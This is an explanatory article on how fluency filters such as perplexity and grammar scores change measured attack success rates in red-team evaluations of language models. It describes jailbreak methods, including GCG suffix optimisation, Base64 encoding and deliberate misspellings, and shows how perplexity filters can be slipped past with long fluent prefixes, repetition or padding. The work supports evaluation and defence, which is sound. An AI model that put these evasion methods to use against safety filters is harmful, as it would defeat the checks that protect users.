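# Filtering red-team prompts for fluency: what it removes and what it does to measured robustness

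## Red-team data and the prompts that look like noise

Red teaming a language model means attacking it under controlled conditions to find out which harmful outputs it will produce and what brings them about. A red-team prompt is a text that a person or a program has written to make the model produce something it should refuse or avoid. Developers and researchers gather these prompts into datasets, and some of them hardly look like language. These include strings of unrelated word fragments, blocks of letters and digits, and questions so badly typed that a reader has to guess what they mean.

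A fluency filter removes prompts that look like noise by rule, usually before anyone computes a safety score or trains a model on the data. Filtering is defensible because ordinary users do not type gibberish, but it may also remove attacks that work, since attackers can type anything.

### What the datasets hold

One basic example of red-team data comes from the AI company Anthropic. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to get an AI assistant to say harmful things. The workers described their plan in a line or two, held a conversation that usually lasted one to four turns, picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn, and rated their own success from 0 to 4. They produced 38,961 attacks, about 80% of which came from about 50 people. *RADAR* (2025) uses 600 of the exchanges to test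 automatic safety evaluators.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses a more recent design that separates the harmful request from its disguise. The team tested about 12,000 plain prompts on 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two. They ranked these by how many models had answered safely and gave the top 75 in each of 11 hazard categories to two human reviewers. The reviewers chose 24 per category, or 264 "seed" prompts in all. They favoured prompts that were "short, direct, grammatically clear" because such text can go through many transformations. The team then rewrote the seeds with twelve known jailbreak techniques (ways to get round a model's safeguards), including encodings, Unicode tricks and small perturbations of the text. The final prompts therefore include noisy text, even though the reviewers favoured fluent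 seeds.

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviews 144 open safety datasets that appeared between June 2018 and December 2024, including bias tests and opinion surveys as well as red-team sets. Academic and non-profit teams made nearly half of them without any industry author. People, mostly the researchers themselves, wrote about half of the datasets by hand, and very few sets record what users naturally type. Of the 102 datasets since 2023, 21 were written entirely by language models. English is the only language in 113 of the 144. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 drew some or all of their material from older ones, so a filter that one team applies can affect a test that another team runs years later.

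These collections are used for evaluation, the sole purpose of 112 of the 144 datasets, and for safety training. Ganguli and colleagues used their workers' choices between replies to train a second model that scores how harmless a reply is. They used that score both to pick the best of 16 candidate replies and as the reward in further training of the assistant. A filter that removes a prompt from a test therefore keeps any failure on that prompt out of the results, while the same filter applied to training data prevents the model from learning from the prompt.

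### Attack success rate and the judge behind it

The standard result of a red-team evaluation is the attack success rate (ASR):

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{attempts that the judge marks as successful}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

The formula is simple, but teams differ over what to count as an attempt. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three versions in use: the average over repeated attempts at each harmful goal, the share of goals for which any of *N* attempts succeeds, and the share for which any of several attack variants succeeds. These versions can give very different results. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a published comparison in which one method scored 0.89 and the other 0.31. The higher-scoring method had 392 attempts at each request, while the other had one. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success,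 the probability that at least one of 392 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 0.98.

The effect of filtering on the result depends on how attempts are scored. If a request appears in ten disguises and the filter removes three, the average success rate over attempts will usually change. A count of requests that succeeded in at least one disguise will change only if the filter removed every disguise that worked.

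The judge is whatever decides whether a response counts as a success or a failure. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds. Phrase matching, which checks for stock refusals such as "I'm sorry", is fast and easy to explain, but it fails when a model apologises and then complies. A general language model with grading instructions handles meaning better, but it costs more, and its verdicts can shift when the vendor updates it. Small trained classifiers are cheap but depend heavily on their training examples. Human review is the usual gold standard but does not scale.

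Every judge makes mistakes, and Chouldechova and colleagues show how these enter the score. Let α be the true probability that an attack succeeds, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. Then, in the simplest case of one response per prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

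In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right on 80% of the responses from each. But the expected scores are 0.46 and 0.60, because the judge's errors lower one score and raise the other.

A judge's error rates depend on the mix of responses it scores, and a fluency filter changes that mix. In the MLCommons work, Maple and colleagues found that their automated judge passed 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe responses as hazardous. By the formula, the measured unsafe rate could then never fall below 37.9%, even for a model that never gave a hazardous response. Yet the overall unsafe rate under attack was 18.65%. The judge must have flagged far fewer safe responses over the full run than those error rates imply, probably because a full run contains many flat refusals that are easy to score.

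Filtering for fluency may also lower the measured attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that unreadable attack text can confuse a model into a rambling reply, which a judge then mistakes for compliance. If so, part of the drop in ASR comes from removing the judge's mistakes, which is a real argument for the filter.

### Six kinds of prompt, and why some are unreadable

Human-written prompts are usually readable, with some slang and typos, while model-written prompts tend to be smoother. *AutoRed* (2025) uses a language model to generate attack instructions in bulk and a verifier to score them. It sends the low-scoring instructions back for rewriting, then tests eight other models on the finished set.

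Encoded prompts are requests rewritten by a reversible rule, such as a letter substitution or Base64, which turns any text into a run of letters, digits and a few symbols. They look like noise to a person, but a model that can undo the rule recovers a clear request. A model that cannot decode the prompt will fail harmlessly, and Maple and colleagues warn that low attack success rates for encoded prompts may reflect this failure rather than refusal.

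Misspelled prompts come both from people who type badly and from attackers who alter characters on purpose, and a filter cannot tell the two apart. Translated prompts are often machine translations. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) takes an English set that earlier researchers assembled from open datasets and translates it directly into Turkish, and one dataset in the SafetyPrompts review covers 106 languages by automatic translation from English. A fluent translation may still score poorly if the scoring model was trained on little text in that language.

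The remaining prompts are machine-optimised, and most fluency filters target these. An automated search picks their tokens, the words and word pieces that a model reads, purely for their effect on the target model. The best-known program, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), attaches a short string to a harmful request and improves the string step by step. At each step it uses the model's gradients to list promising replacements for every token in the string, tests a random batch of single swaps, and keeps the swap that most reduces a loss, a number that falls as the model gets closer to answering. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) used 20-token strings and 500 steps in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*.

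*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) attributes GCG's nonsensical output to its loss, which does not reward fluency or grammar. Only a tiny fraction of all possible 20-token strings are sentences, so a search that doesn't favour them will almost always produce something else. Unreadable text doesn't hurt the attacker either, because, as Jain and colleagues point out, nobody checks what goes into a language model, whereas an altered photograph may have to look normal to a human viewer.

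### Perplexity, worked through

To filter for fluency a team needs a number to rank prompts by, a naturalness score. The most common is perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to some language model. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, gives the usual formula for a text *W* of *n* tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(W) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \Pr(w_i \mid w_{<i})\right)$$

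Here Pr(*wᵢ* | *w*₍<ᵢ₎) is the probability that the model gives to token number *i* after reading the tokens before it.

As an invented example, a model might give the four tokens of a text the probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The negative natural logarithms are 1.609, 2.303, 0.693 and 0.916, which sum to 5.521 and average 1.380. The exponential of that average is 3.98, so the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

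If the last token is replaced with a bizarre one to which the model assigns a probability of 0.0001, the average rises to 3.454 and the perplexity to 31.6, roughly eight times the original 3.98. The same token has much less effect in a longer prompt. With 99 other tokens that average 1.380, as the original four did, the perplexity is only 4.3. Some filters therefore compute perplexity over short stretches of a prompt (windowed perplexity), so that the average doesn't hide a strange passage. Some papers report the logarithm of perplexity, 1.38 instead of 3.98, so a cut-off from one paper can be meaningless in another.

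Perplexity picks out machine-optimised text. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), log-perplexity under a small language model almost perfectly separates real user queries from 128 strings produced by a GCG-based method for marking ownership of a model.

But a text with a high score can still be meaningful and written by a person. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example using the older model GPT-2. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 136.60. "This film is bad", which means the opposite, has 237.38, and "This film is goodd", which only adds a typing error, has 1044.97. A cut-off between the last two numbers would keep the sentence that reverses the meaning and remove the one with the typing error. This would be a false removal, meaning that the filter discards a prompt an ordinary person could have written.

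### Three places for the same rule

A team can apply a fluency rule, such as "reject anything with a perplexity above *T*", to the dataset, to inputs before they reach the model, or inside the program that generates attacks.

When applied to the dataset, the fluency rule is a data filter. The prompts it rejects never reach the model during the test and are left out of the robustness calculation. They form a discard set that someone can read.

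When the rule is used as an input filter in front of a deployed model, it is part of the system under attack, so a blocked prompt counts as a failed attack and stays in the denominator of the attack success rate. The filter can also block honest users. The perplexity filters that Jain and colleagues tried stopped nearly all the GCG prompts, but they also flagged between 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions, averaged over five models.

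When the fluency rule is built into the program that generates the prompts, it becomes part of the search. Jain and colleagues added a perplexity term to the attack's loss, so the program balanced effect on the model against fluency. Such a search rejects unreadable candidates before they become test prompts, and unless someone logs the search, there is no record of them to inspect.

Researchers do confuse data filters with defences. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) removes the 10% or 20% of attack prompts with the highest perplexity, reports the success ratio among those that remain, and calls the procedure a defence. But a defence has to be evaluated on every prompt that attackers sent, and this ratio describes only the prompts left after data filtering.

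Removing odd prompts can make a model look either more or less robust. In the MLCommons results, the encoding and perturbation categories succeeded between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time, against 35.7% for role-play and templates, so removing them would have raised the average attack success rate. If a model is weak to optimised strings, removing odd prompts would lower that average.

If a team scores the same model before and after filtering, any difference in score comes from the change to the test. Published comparisons rarely isolate one change like this. The gap between unsafe rates with and without attacks was 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark and 7.57 in version 1.0, but Maple and colleagues caution against taking the drop as direct evidence of safer models, because the models, seeds, attacks and judge all differ between the versions. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues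 reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and want designers to map what a benchmark can and cannot measure. A fluency filter changes what a benchmark can measure, but it is easy to leave out of a write-up, and readers may then be unable to tell whether a better score reflects a safer model or a narrower test.

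## Deciding whether unnatural prompts belong in the test

Whether to drop unreadable prompts depends on what a team wants its attack success rate to estimate: how often the model fails in ordinary use, how often it fails against an attacker with stated limits, or the worst failure any input could cause. A string of random-looking fragments has almost no bearing on ordinary use, but it may produce the worst failure.

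Researchers had a similar argument about image classifiers. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained that papers on defences rarely spelled out what a realistic attacker could do. They sorted attackers by the inputs they could use. The most restricted attacker is given an input and may change it only in ways a person cannot notice. Others may make visible changes that preserve the content, as when a pirate crops the video of a boxing match to get it past a copyright detector, or may use any input that looks genuine to a person. A spammer can write anything that still delivers the advertisement, and a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can show the camera anything. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers had to make undetectable changes and found no convincing case.

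An attacker who wants harmful instructions from a chat model is most like the spammer, because the prompt can take any form as long as the model understands the request. A fluency requirement adds a restriction on this attacker, and a team that imposes one should be able to justify it.

### What each estimate needs

The failure rate in ordinary use is a weighted average:

$$F=\sum_k w_k f_k$$

Here *wₖ* is the share of real traffic made up of prompts of kind *k*, and *fₖ* is the model's failure rate on them. Suppose 95% of prompts are fluent and fail 1% of the time, while 5% are badly typed and fail 4% of the time. The true failure rate is 1.15%. A test set filtered for fluency gives 1%, and an unfiltered one in which half the prompts are badly typed gives 2.5%. The filtered estimate is closer only because the weight it sets to zero is small. Weighting the badly typed prompts at 5% gives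 the true rate.

The usual argument for filtering is that ordinary users do not type gibberish. This is correct for machine-optimised strings, whose share of ordinary traffic must be close to zero, but wrong for typing errors, slang and languages other than English, which ordinary people produce all the time. A filter also cannot turn a red-team set into a sample of ordinary use, because the fluent prompts that remain are still attacks. To estimate *F*, a team needs traffic logs, or at least a defensible guess at the weights.

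If the test is meant to find the worst failure, it doesn't matter what users usually type, and filtering can only hide failures. When a request counts as broken if any prompt carrying it succeeds, removing prompts can only lower the share of broken requests or leave it unchanged. Gilmer and colleagues describe a related warning sign they call hardness inversion, in which a model appears more robust against an attacker with more freedom. The model can't really be more robust against the freer attacker's best attack, because that attacker could always copy the restricted one. If a search without a fluency limit finds fewer successes than a search with one, the unrestricted search probably got stuck, and the team should not conclude that gibberish is harmless.

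An estimate of robustness against a limited attacker depends on the limits the team specifies, such as skill, number of tries, access to the model's weights, and whether a person will see the prompt. Filtering for fluency makes sense if one of those limits forces the attacker to write fluently. The way users usually write doesn't limit an attacker, who has no reason to imitate them unless someone is checking the prompts.

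### What Adversarial GLUE removed

A better argument for filtering is that some attack examples are defective. When a program alters a text to fool a classifier, the altered text is still scored against the original's correct answer. If the program replaces "good" in a film review with a word that people read as negative, and the classifier then answers "negative", the scoring script records a successful attack even though the classifier was right. Enough examples like this will make a model look less robust than it is.

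In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) aimed to remove such examples from a large benchmark. They applied 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. The tasks included judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Eight of the methods were programs that swap words, insert typos or restructure sentences. The other six added distracting text or drew on examples that people had written, and Wang and colleagues accepted these without further curation.

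Wang and colleagues ran the eight programs against three models and kept only the examples that fooled all three. They then discarded word-level examples that changed more than 15% of the words, and kept the sentence-level examples that an automatic score rated closest in meaning to the originals. Five crowdworkers labelled each remaining example, and it was kept only if at least four of them agreed on a label and that label matched the original.

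The figures below are plain averages over the five tasks. The share removed is one minus the ratio of curated to raw success, which Wang and colleagues calculate separately for each task.

| Attack | How it alters the text | Raw success (%) | Curated success (%) | Share removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SememePSO | Swaps words using a knowledge base of meanings | 72.4 | 4.7 | 93.9 |
| TextFooler | Swaps in words with similar vectors | 69.6 | 4.7 | 94.0 |
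| TextBugger | Inserts typos | 76.8 | 7.9 | 89.6 |
| CompAttack | Combines several word-level methods | 58.1 | 4.2 | 92.1 |
| BERT-ATTACK | Swaps in words that a language model predicts | 56.2 | 3.1 | 94.4 |
| T3 | Perturbs the sentence through its syntax tree | 85.2 | 6.0 | 93.4 |
| SCPN | Paraphrases into a chosen sentence structure | 70.7 | 5.5 | 92.6 |
| AdvFever | Rewrites by fixed rules | 2.1 | 0.6 | 81.6 |

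Wang and colleagues write that around 90% of the examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators. Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024) repeat the claim in *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* to explain why their Tibetan benchmark needs human annotators. But the 90% includes examples that Wang and colleagues discarded before the annotators saw them. For the five word-level attacks, averaged over the tasks, they discarded about 55% of all examples for failing to fool the other models and another 26% for changing too many words. Nobody checked how many of these had lost their meaning. The annotators removed only about 12% of all examples, but that was roughly 63% of the ones they saw. The 63% is the better figure to quote, and it is still a bad result for the attacks.

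Adversarial GLUE is a good precedent for checking validity, but not for a perplexity cut-off. Its annotators checked whether the meaning and label had survived, not whether the text was fluent, and Wang and colleagues deliberately kept typos and grammatical errors as long as people still agreed on the answer. TextBugger, the typo program, had the highest curated success of the eight. On film reviews, the annotators rejected under 3% of its examples, compared with 12% for the average word-level attack. But a single extra letter can multiply a sentence's perplexity several times over, as the "goodd" film review showed. A perplexity filter would therefore tend to discard the examples on which the annotators agreed most.

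Cao and colleagues combine the two tests in one score. Three annotators rate each Tibetan text from 1 to 5 for how close it is to the original in both appearance and meaning, and the text stays only if all three give it a 4 or 5. A text that any reader would understand can fail because it looks different from the original.

### Meaning and naturalness come apart

The clearest evidence that validity and naturalness differ comes from *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023). In the study, 378 adults read a mixture of untouched film and service reviews and versions altered by nine word-swapping attacks. Participants gave the expected label to 88.78% of the untouched reviews and 71.86% of the altered ones, so the attacks account for a drop of about 17 percentage points. Counting all 28% of the altered reviews that didn't get the expected label as invalid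 would overstate the attacks' effect, because 11% of the untouched reviews didn't get it either.

It also came mostly from particular attacks. People chose the expected label only 55.4% of the time for BAE and CLARE, which is close to chance, but 87.5% of the time for IGA, about as often as for unaltered text.

Participants also guessed whether a computer had altered each text. They suspected 60.33% of the altered reviews and 21.43% of the untouched ones. Naturalness was a poor guide to validity, because the attacks that did the most damage to meaning weren't the ones people suspected most. BAE changed the meaning more often than IGA, but people suspected 50.6% of BAE's texts and 59.1% of IGA's, so a filter based on these judgments would favour BAE.

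Dyrmishi and colleagues also conclude that grammar errors do not explain suspicion, but this conclusion looks shaky. Their questionnaire asked whether the text respects grammar rules. Participants suspected 44.6% of the altered texts in the "yes" column and 73.0% of those in the "no" column. If the columns hold answers to that question, ungrammatical texts drew more suspicion, as one would expect. Dyrmishi and colleagues interpret the columns the other way round. This result alone does not justify dropping grammar from a naturalness score.

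All the texts in the study were English reviews of at most 50 words in which a program had swapped words. Its percentages therefore don't apply to jailbreak prompts, though the distinction between the two properties still does.

### When there is no label

A chat model has no answer key, so label validity needs a replacement. A natural replacement is to check whether the prompt still contains the harmful request, just as a spam message must still contain its advertisement. Malware only has to keep working, so, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, human perception may play no part.

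Many unnatural prompts are valid by this standard. A GCG prompt still contains the request in plain words, even if the rest is unreadable. A Base64 prompt would fail an Adversarial GLUE check because crowdworkers could not read it, but its request is intact. A fluent paraphrase, however, can be invalid if a language model has softened a demand for instructions into a question about history. That prompt will pass a fluency filter, but it won't test whether the target model provides the instructions.

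To check a prompt, a reviewer can undo the encoding or translation and ask whether a full answer to the result would satisfy the original request, and vice versa. This takes longer than computing perplexity, but it catches the defect that matters, which is a change in what the prompt asks for.

A prompt that no longer contains a recognisable harmful request can raise or lower the measured attack success rate, depending on the judge. If the model gives a harmless answer, a judge that checks for harmful content will record a failed attack, while one that checks only for refusal phrases will record a success. In both cases the prompt should be left out of estimates for ordinary use or for a limited attacker, because it no longer tests how the model handles the request. But if the model responds to such a prompt with something dangerous, the prompt should be kept as evidence, because that output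 is a finding in its own right.

### Would a cheap defence stop it anyway?

Another argument for filtering is that gibberish poses little threat because it is easy to block. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) argues that people and grammar checkers can easily spot invalid words and broken syntax, so such changes would hardly work against a real system. It makes an exception for examples meant to harden a model through training. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to chat models. It requires attack prompts to look natural because simple filters can stop unnatural ones, and it cites the perplexity experiments by Jain and colleagues.

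The argument that gibberish is easy to block applies only if the model has a filter, and many models run without one. If the product does have a filter, the team can test the model and filter together. Deleting the prompts beforehand assumes that the filter works, which is one of the things the team should test.

Old attack strings also make filtering look easier than it is. Gilmer and colleagues observe that a defender has a large advantage when the attacker moves first, because a fixed collection of attacks has statistical regularities that a detector can learn. A stored red-team dataset is one such collection. A live attacker who knows about the filter can search for new prompts that pass it.

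So the argument has some force for a limited attacker, provided that the deployed system has the filter and the attacker cannot adapt to it. It has no force for the worst failure, where the attacker is assumed to know everything. It is mostly irrelevant to ordinary use, because those users are not attacking anything and an input filter matters to them only if it blocks them by mistake.

Fluency scores are also an imperfect way to detect gibberish. Lee and colleagues give three grammatical prompts with total log-probabilities of −83.09, −87.53 and −25.96 under their reference model. The last is a short request about disrupting a pharmacy, and the other two are longer and clumsier. Because these totals are sums over tokens, length alone lowers a prompt's score, and a cut-off at −50 would discard the two longer prompts even though they are readable.

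### Who reads the prompt?

The main argument against filtering is that attackers gain little from looking natural if no person sees what they type. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) make this argument about people trying to get abusive posts past an automatic detector. Because these people want to evade the detector and still convey the abuse, Chen and colleagues rank fooling the detector, preserving the meaning and using few queries above perplexity and grammar.

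Real attackers mostly use crude methods. They insert a space into a word, swap two letters, replace a letter with a similar-looking digit, or add friendly words at the end. Chen and colleagues wrote a program that uses six such tricks and ran it against detectors. On a collection of hateful and offensive tweets, it succeeded 72.4% of the time with an average of 18.5 queries, while TextFooler, which chooses synonyms with some care, succeeded 10.4% of the time with an average of 78. The program did much worse on one set of spam emails, where it succeeded only 1.1% of the time. Still, the tweet result challenges the common assumption that attackers with limited skill stick to fluent prompts. Someone with no technical skill will not run a gradient search, but may well misspell words on purpose or paste a request into a free Base64 converter. A team that filters for fluency because it expects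 amateur attackers would therefore remove the kinds of prompts those attackers may well use.

Machine-optimised strings are a harder case, because an amateur can copy one that someone else computed. The importance of this depends on whether the string works on a different model. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which GCG strings made for one model failed to transfer to others. A team that accepts this finding could leave the strings out of a test that assumes an unskilled attacker, unless the model's weights are public and anyone could have run the search on that model.

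Sometimes a person does read the text. Chen and colleagues concede that fluency helps spam and fake news. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) adds product reviews and phishing emails, which must get past software and then convince a person. The nearest equivalent for a chat model is an attacker who hides instructions in an email that an assistant will process and the recipient may also open. A team testing that situation has good reason to require plausible text.

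Even then, perplexity may be the wrong measure of plausibility. Tonni and colleagues compare two altered versions of a film review. One changes "graced" to "gaced", which readers might take for a typo. The other replaces several words with near-synonyms, so that "teen comedies" becomes "childish comedies" and "realism" becomes "lifelike". The second version looks much more suspicious, but a spelling check would accept it and reject the first.

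If the test is meant to find the worst failure, we can assume that nobody reads the prompts, because the attacker has no restrictions. Whether anybody reads them doesn't matter when testing ordinary use, because nobody is trying to hide anything.

### Odd text can expose a real weakness

Some strange inputs also reveal faults that matter for ordinary inputs too. Two of the methods in Adversarial GLUE add text that should not change the answer: random web addresses and user handles, or empty statements such as "and true is true". All ten models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower on these examples than on any of the five word-level categories. DeBERTa, the best of them on average, got 47.2% right with the distractions and 74.9% right with typos. These are small classifiers from 2021, so their scores are little evidence of how often a current chat model would fail. But a model that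 changes its answer because of an irrelevant web address has a real defect, and people paste web addresses into their messages every day.

Before dropping an odd prompt from an estimate of ordinary use, a team should replace the odd part with something users really type and test it again. If the same failure appears, it belongs in the estimate, with the weight given to the ordinary version. If the failure disappears, the team can leave the prompt out. An estimate of what a limited attacker could do should include the prompt if that attacker could have produced or copied it. An estimate of the worst failure should always include it, although someone should read the model's response to check that the judge has not mistaken rambling for compliance.

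The table shows how these arguments apply to the kinds of prompt a fluency filter is likely to remove, and to fluent prompts that no longer contain their original request.

| Kind of prompt | Ordinary use | Limited attacker | Worst failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request no longer present, however fluent | Remove | Remove | Remove, unless the output is itself dangerous |
| Misspelled or ungrammatical | Keep, weighted by its share of real traffic | Keep; unskilled attackers write these | Keep |
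| Not in English | Keep, weighted by its share of real traffic | Keep if the attacker knows the language or can use a translator | Keep |
| Encoded | Remove, unless traffic logs contain such prompts | Keep; free tools produce them | Keep |
| Machine-optimised string | Remove, after checking for the same failure on ordinary text | Keep if the attacker can run the search or copy a string that works on this model | Keep, and read the successful responses |
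| Implausible to a person who will see it | Judge by the rows above | Remove if the attack depends on that person's trust | Keep |
| Blocked by the product's own input filter | Keep, and count wrongly blocked users separately | Keep, and count as a failed attack | Keep, and search again with the filter known |

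## Choosing a naturalness score and a cut-off

Once a team has decided which prompts to drop, it needs a score that separates them from the rest, and a cut-off. No available score measures readability directly. Each measures something that usually accompanies readability, such as predictability or correct grammar, and misclassifies prompts where the two differ.

### Perplexity of the whole prompt

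Whole-prompt perplexity averages over every token, using the formula given earlier. It takes one pass through a language model and no training examples. It catches machine-optimised strings well when they make up much of the prompt. But it measures how predictable a text is, and readable text can be hard to predict. Adding one letter to the film review raised its perplexity under GPT-2 from 136.60 to 1044.97.

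*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, the source of that example, also reports average perplexities for whole sets of altered sentences. Its own attack, Charmer, changed an average of 1.14 characters in short sentences from an inference test, and the results had an average perplexity of 999. BERT-ATTACK, which swaps whole words, changed about seven characters per sentence, and its results averaged 290. On news items, which are much longer, Charmer changed an average of 3.68 characters, but the altered texts averaged only 161. A cut-off of 500 would therefore tend to remove a short sentence with one typo and keep a news item with four.

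Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, measured the effect of length more directly. They ran a large version of GPT-2 over 2,786 passages from well-rated Wikipedia articles, from 3 to 481 tokens long. Most passages under 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000, and the scores became fairly stable only above 100 tokens. A 17-token sentence about the emperor Nero scored 77.3 and a 10-token one scored 187.9, but the two together scored 60.6. The first tokens of a text are hard to predict because little context precedes them, and they make up most of a short prompt. Some of the high scores may come from section headings, which this Wikipedia collection stores as separate lines, but the Nero sentences are ordinary prose.

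Repetition lowers perplexity because a model soon assigns the repeated words a high probability. When Wang and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of each passage twelve times, average perplexity fell from 412 to 4.84, and no passage's perplexity rose. Padding can also lower perplexity. In *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022), putting a long run of nonsense words in front of a short Chinese sentence reduced its perplexity from 17.21 to 5.85. A red-team prompt that consists of one word typed three hundred times will therefore pass almost any perplexity filter. Removing such prompts requires a separate check, such as the share of five-word sequences that occur only once.

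Punctuation also affects perplexity more than it should. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, removing only the last punctuation mark from each passage raised the average from 169 to 280. A few extreme passages drive these averages (the standard deviation of the originals was about six times their mean), so the typical change may be much smaller. The effect still matters because people often leave off the final full stop when they chat with a model.

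### Perplexity in short stretches

Averaging causes a different problem when a strange passage sits inside a long and otherwise fluent prompt. Suppose a prompt has a fluent request of 100 tokens followed by a 20-token machine-optimised string. The scoring model gives the tokens of the request an average negative log-probability of 3, which is a perplexity of about 20. It gives the tokens of the string an average of 9, or a perplexity of about 8,100. For the whole prompt,

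$$\frac{100\times 3+20\times 9}{120}=4,\qquad e^{4}\approx 55$$

The prompt has a perplexity of 55, well below GPT-2's 136.60 for "This film is good". If the request had only 15 tokens, the same ending would bring the prompt's perplexity to about 620. Whole-prompt perplexity therefore misses strange endings mainly in long prompts, and tests on short requests will overstate how well it detects them.

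Windowed perplexity avoids this by scoring short stretches of *m* tokens and keeping the highest value:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{window}}(W)=\max_j\ \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=j}^{j+m-1}\log \Pr(w_i\mid w_{<i})\right)$$

With windows of ten tokens, the example has ten windows that score about 20 and two that score about 8,100. The prompt's score is now about 8,100, so any sensible cut-off will exclude it.

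The window has to suit the length of the passages it should find. Jain and colleagues tried several window lengths on strings of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, and ten tokens worked best on average. In the example above, a 5-token string would fill only half of a ten-token window and raise its perplexity to about 400. If the string were split three and two between neighbouring windows, the higher of their perplexities would be only about 120. Overlapping windows that move forward one token at a time avoid this split. They add almost no computation, because the model has already produced a probability for every token.

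Scoring by window has the same problem as scoring short texts. A surname, a web address or a line of code can dominate the score of ten tokens, although it would barely affect the score of a hundred. Long prompts are also more likely to be removed because they have more windows. If 1% of ordinary windows exceed the cut-off, and windows are independent, an ordinary prompt with ten windows has a 9.6% chance of removal. The team should therefore set the cut-off using the highest window score from each prompt, not the pooled scores of all windows. It should also include the preceding text as context when scoring a window, because otherwise the first tokens of every window look surprising.

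### Counting word pairs

A much older kind of language model can do the same job with a table of counts. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, counted how often each token follows each other token in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, Reddit posts and scientific papers. They add one to every count, so that a pair missing from the data does not get a probability of zero. In symbols,

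$$\Pr(b\mid a)=\frac{C(a,b)+1}{C(a)+V}$$

where *C*(*a*,*b*) is the number of times token *b* follows token *a*, *C*(*a*) is the number of times *a* occurs, and *V* is the number of different tokens. Take a token that occurs a million times, with *V* at 32,000. A follower that the table has seen 50,000 times gets a probability of 0.048, and one that it has never seen gets about one in a million. Boreiko and colleagues turn these probabilities into a perplexity over a moving window of eight tokens.

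This score needs no graphics processor, because each probability is a lookup. A reviewer can also see which pair of tokens put a prompt over the cut-off, which is hard to explain with a neural network. The score stays the same whichever model is under test. On ordinary instructions it correlates well with perplexity under Llama 2, though its values can be far higher (Boreiko and colleagues use a cut-off of 38,276).

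The table's weakness is that it only covers pairs of adjacent words. Every pair in a string like "in the end of the first time of the day" is common, so the prompt passes even though the whole is meaningless. The table also can't account for context that makes a rare pair sensible. It will penalise misspellings, unusual names and, to very different degrees, languages other than English.

### Grammar, acceptability and gibberish

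Rule-based grammar checkers look for particular mistakes. LanguageTool, which is open source, checks text against a large collection of error patterns and a spelling dictionary. A team can turn its output into a score by dividing the number of errors by the number of words. LanguageTool catches misspelled words, doubled words and verbs that don't agree with their subjects, and it explains each error it flags, which helps a reviewer.

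A grammar checker is poor at detecting nonsense. Its rules are written to catch the mistakes that writers make, so it may find little wrong with twenty unrelated words in a row if they are all in the dictionary. It will also flag several errors in a hurried lower-case message that everyone can understand. This is nearly the opposite of what a team needs if it wants to keep human prompts and remove machine-optimised ones.

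Acceptability classifiers are usually trained on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, about 10,600 English sentences that linguists published as examples of what speakers accept and reject. The classifier takes a sentence and returns the probability that it is acceptable. It should detect scrambled word order that a grammar checker misses, because it scores the sentence as a whole.

An acceptability classifier has learned to judge only grammar. A good one should pass Noam Chomsky's example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless. The training sentences are also short and tidy, while red-team prompts contain lists, dialogue, code and half-sentences, so a team would have to split each prompt into sentences and then combine the scores. Averaging the scores hides one strange sentence among twenty good ones, as it does with perplexity, and taking the minimum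 gives the whole prompt a low score for a single fragment.

Gibberish classifiers test more directly for nonsense. The simplest ones count letter pairs, so "xq" and "zv" lower the score and "th" raises it. They catch random typing and most Base64, but they miss real words in random order. Other classifiers learn from examples of clean text and noise, and they can recognise jumbled words if the training data included them. Their results on unfamiliar kinds of noise are hard to predict.

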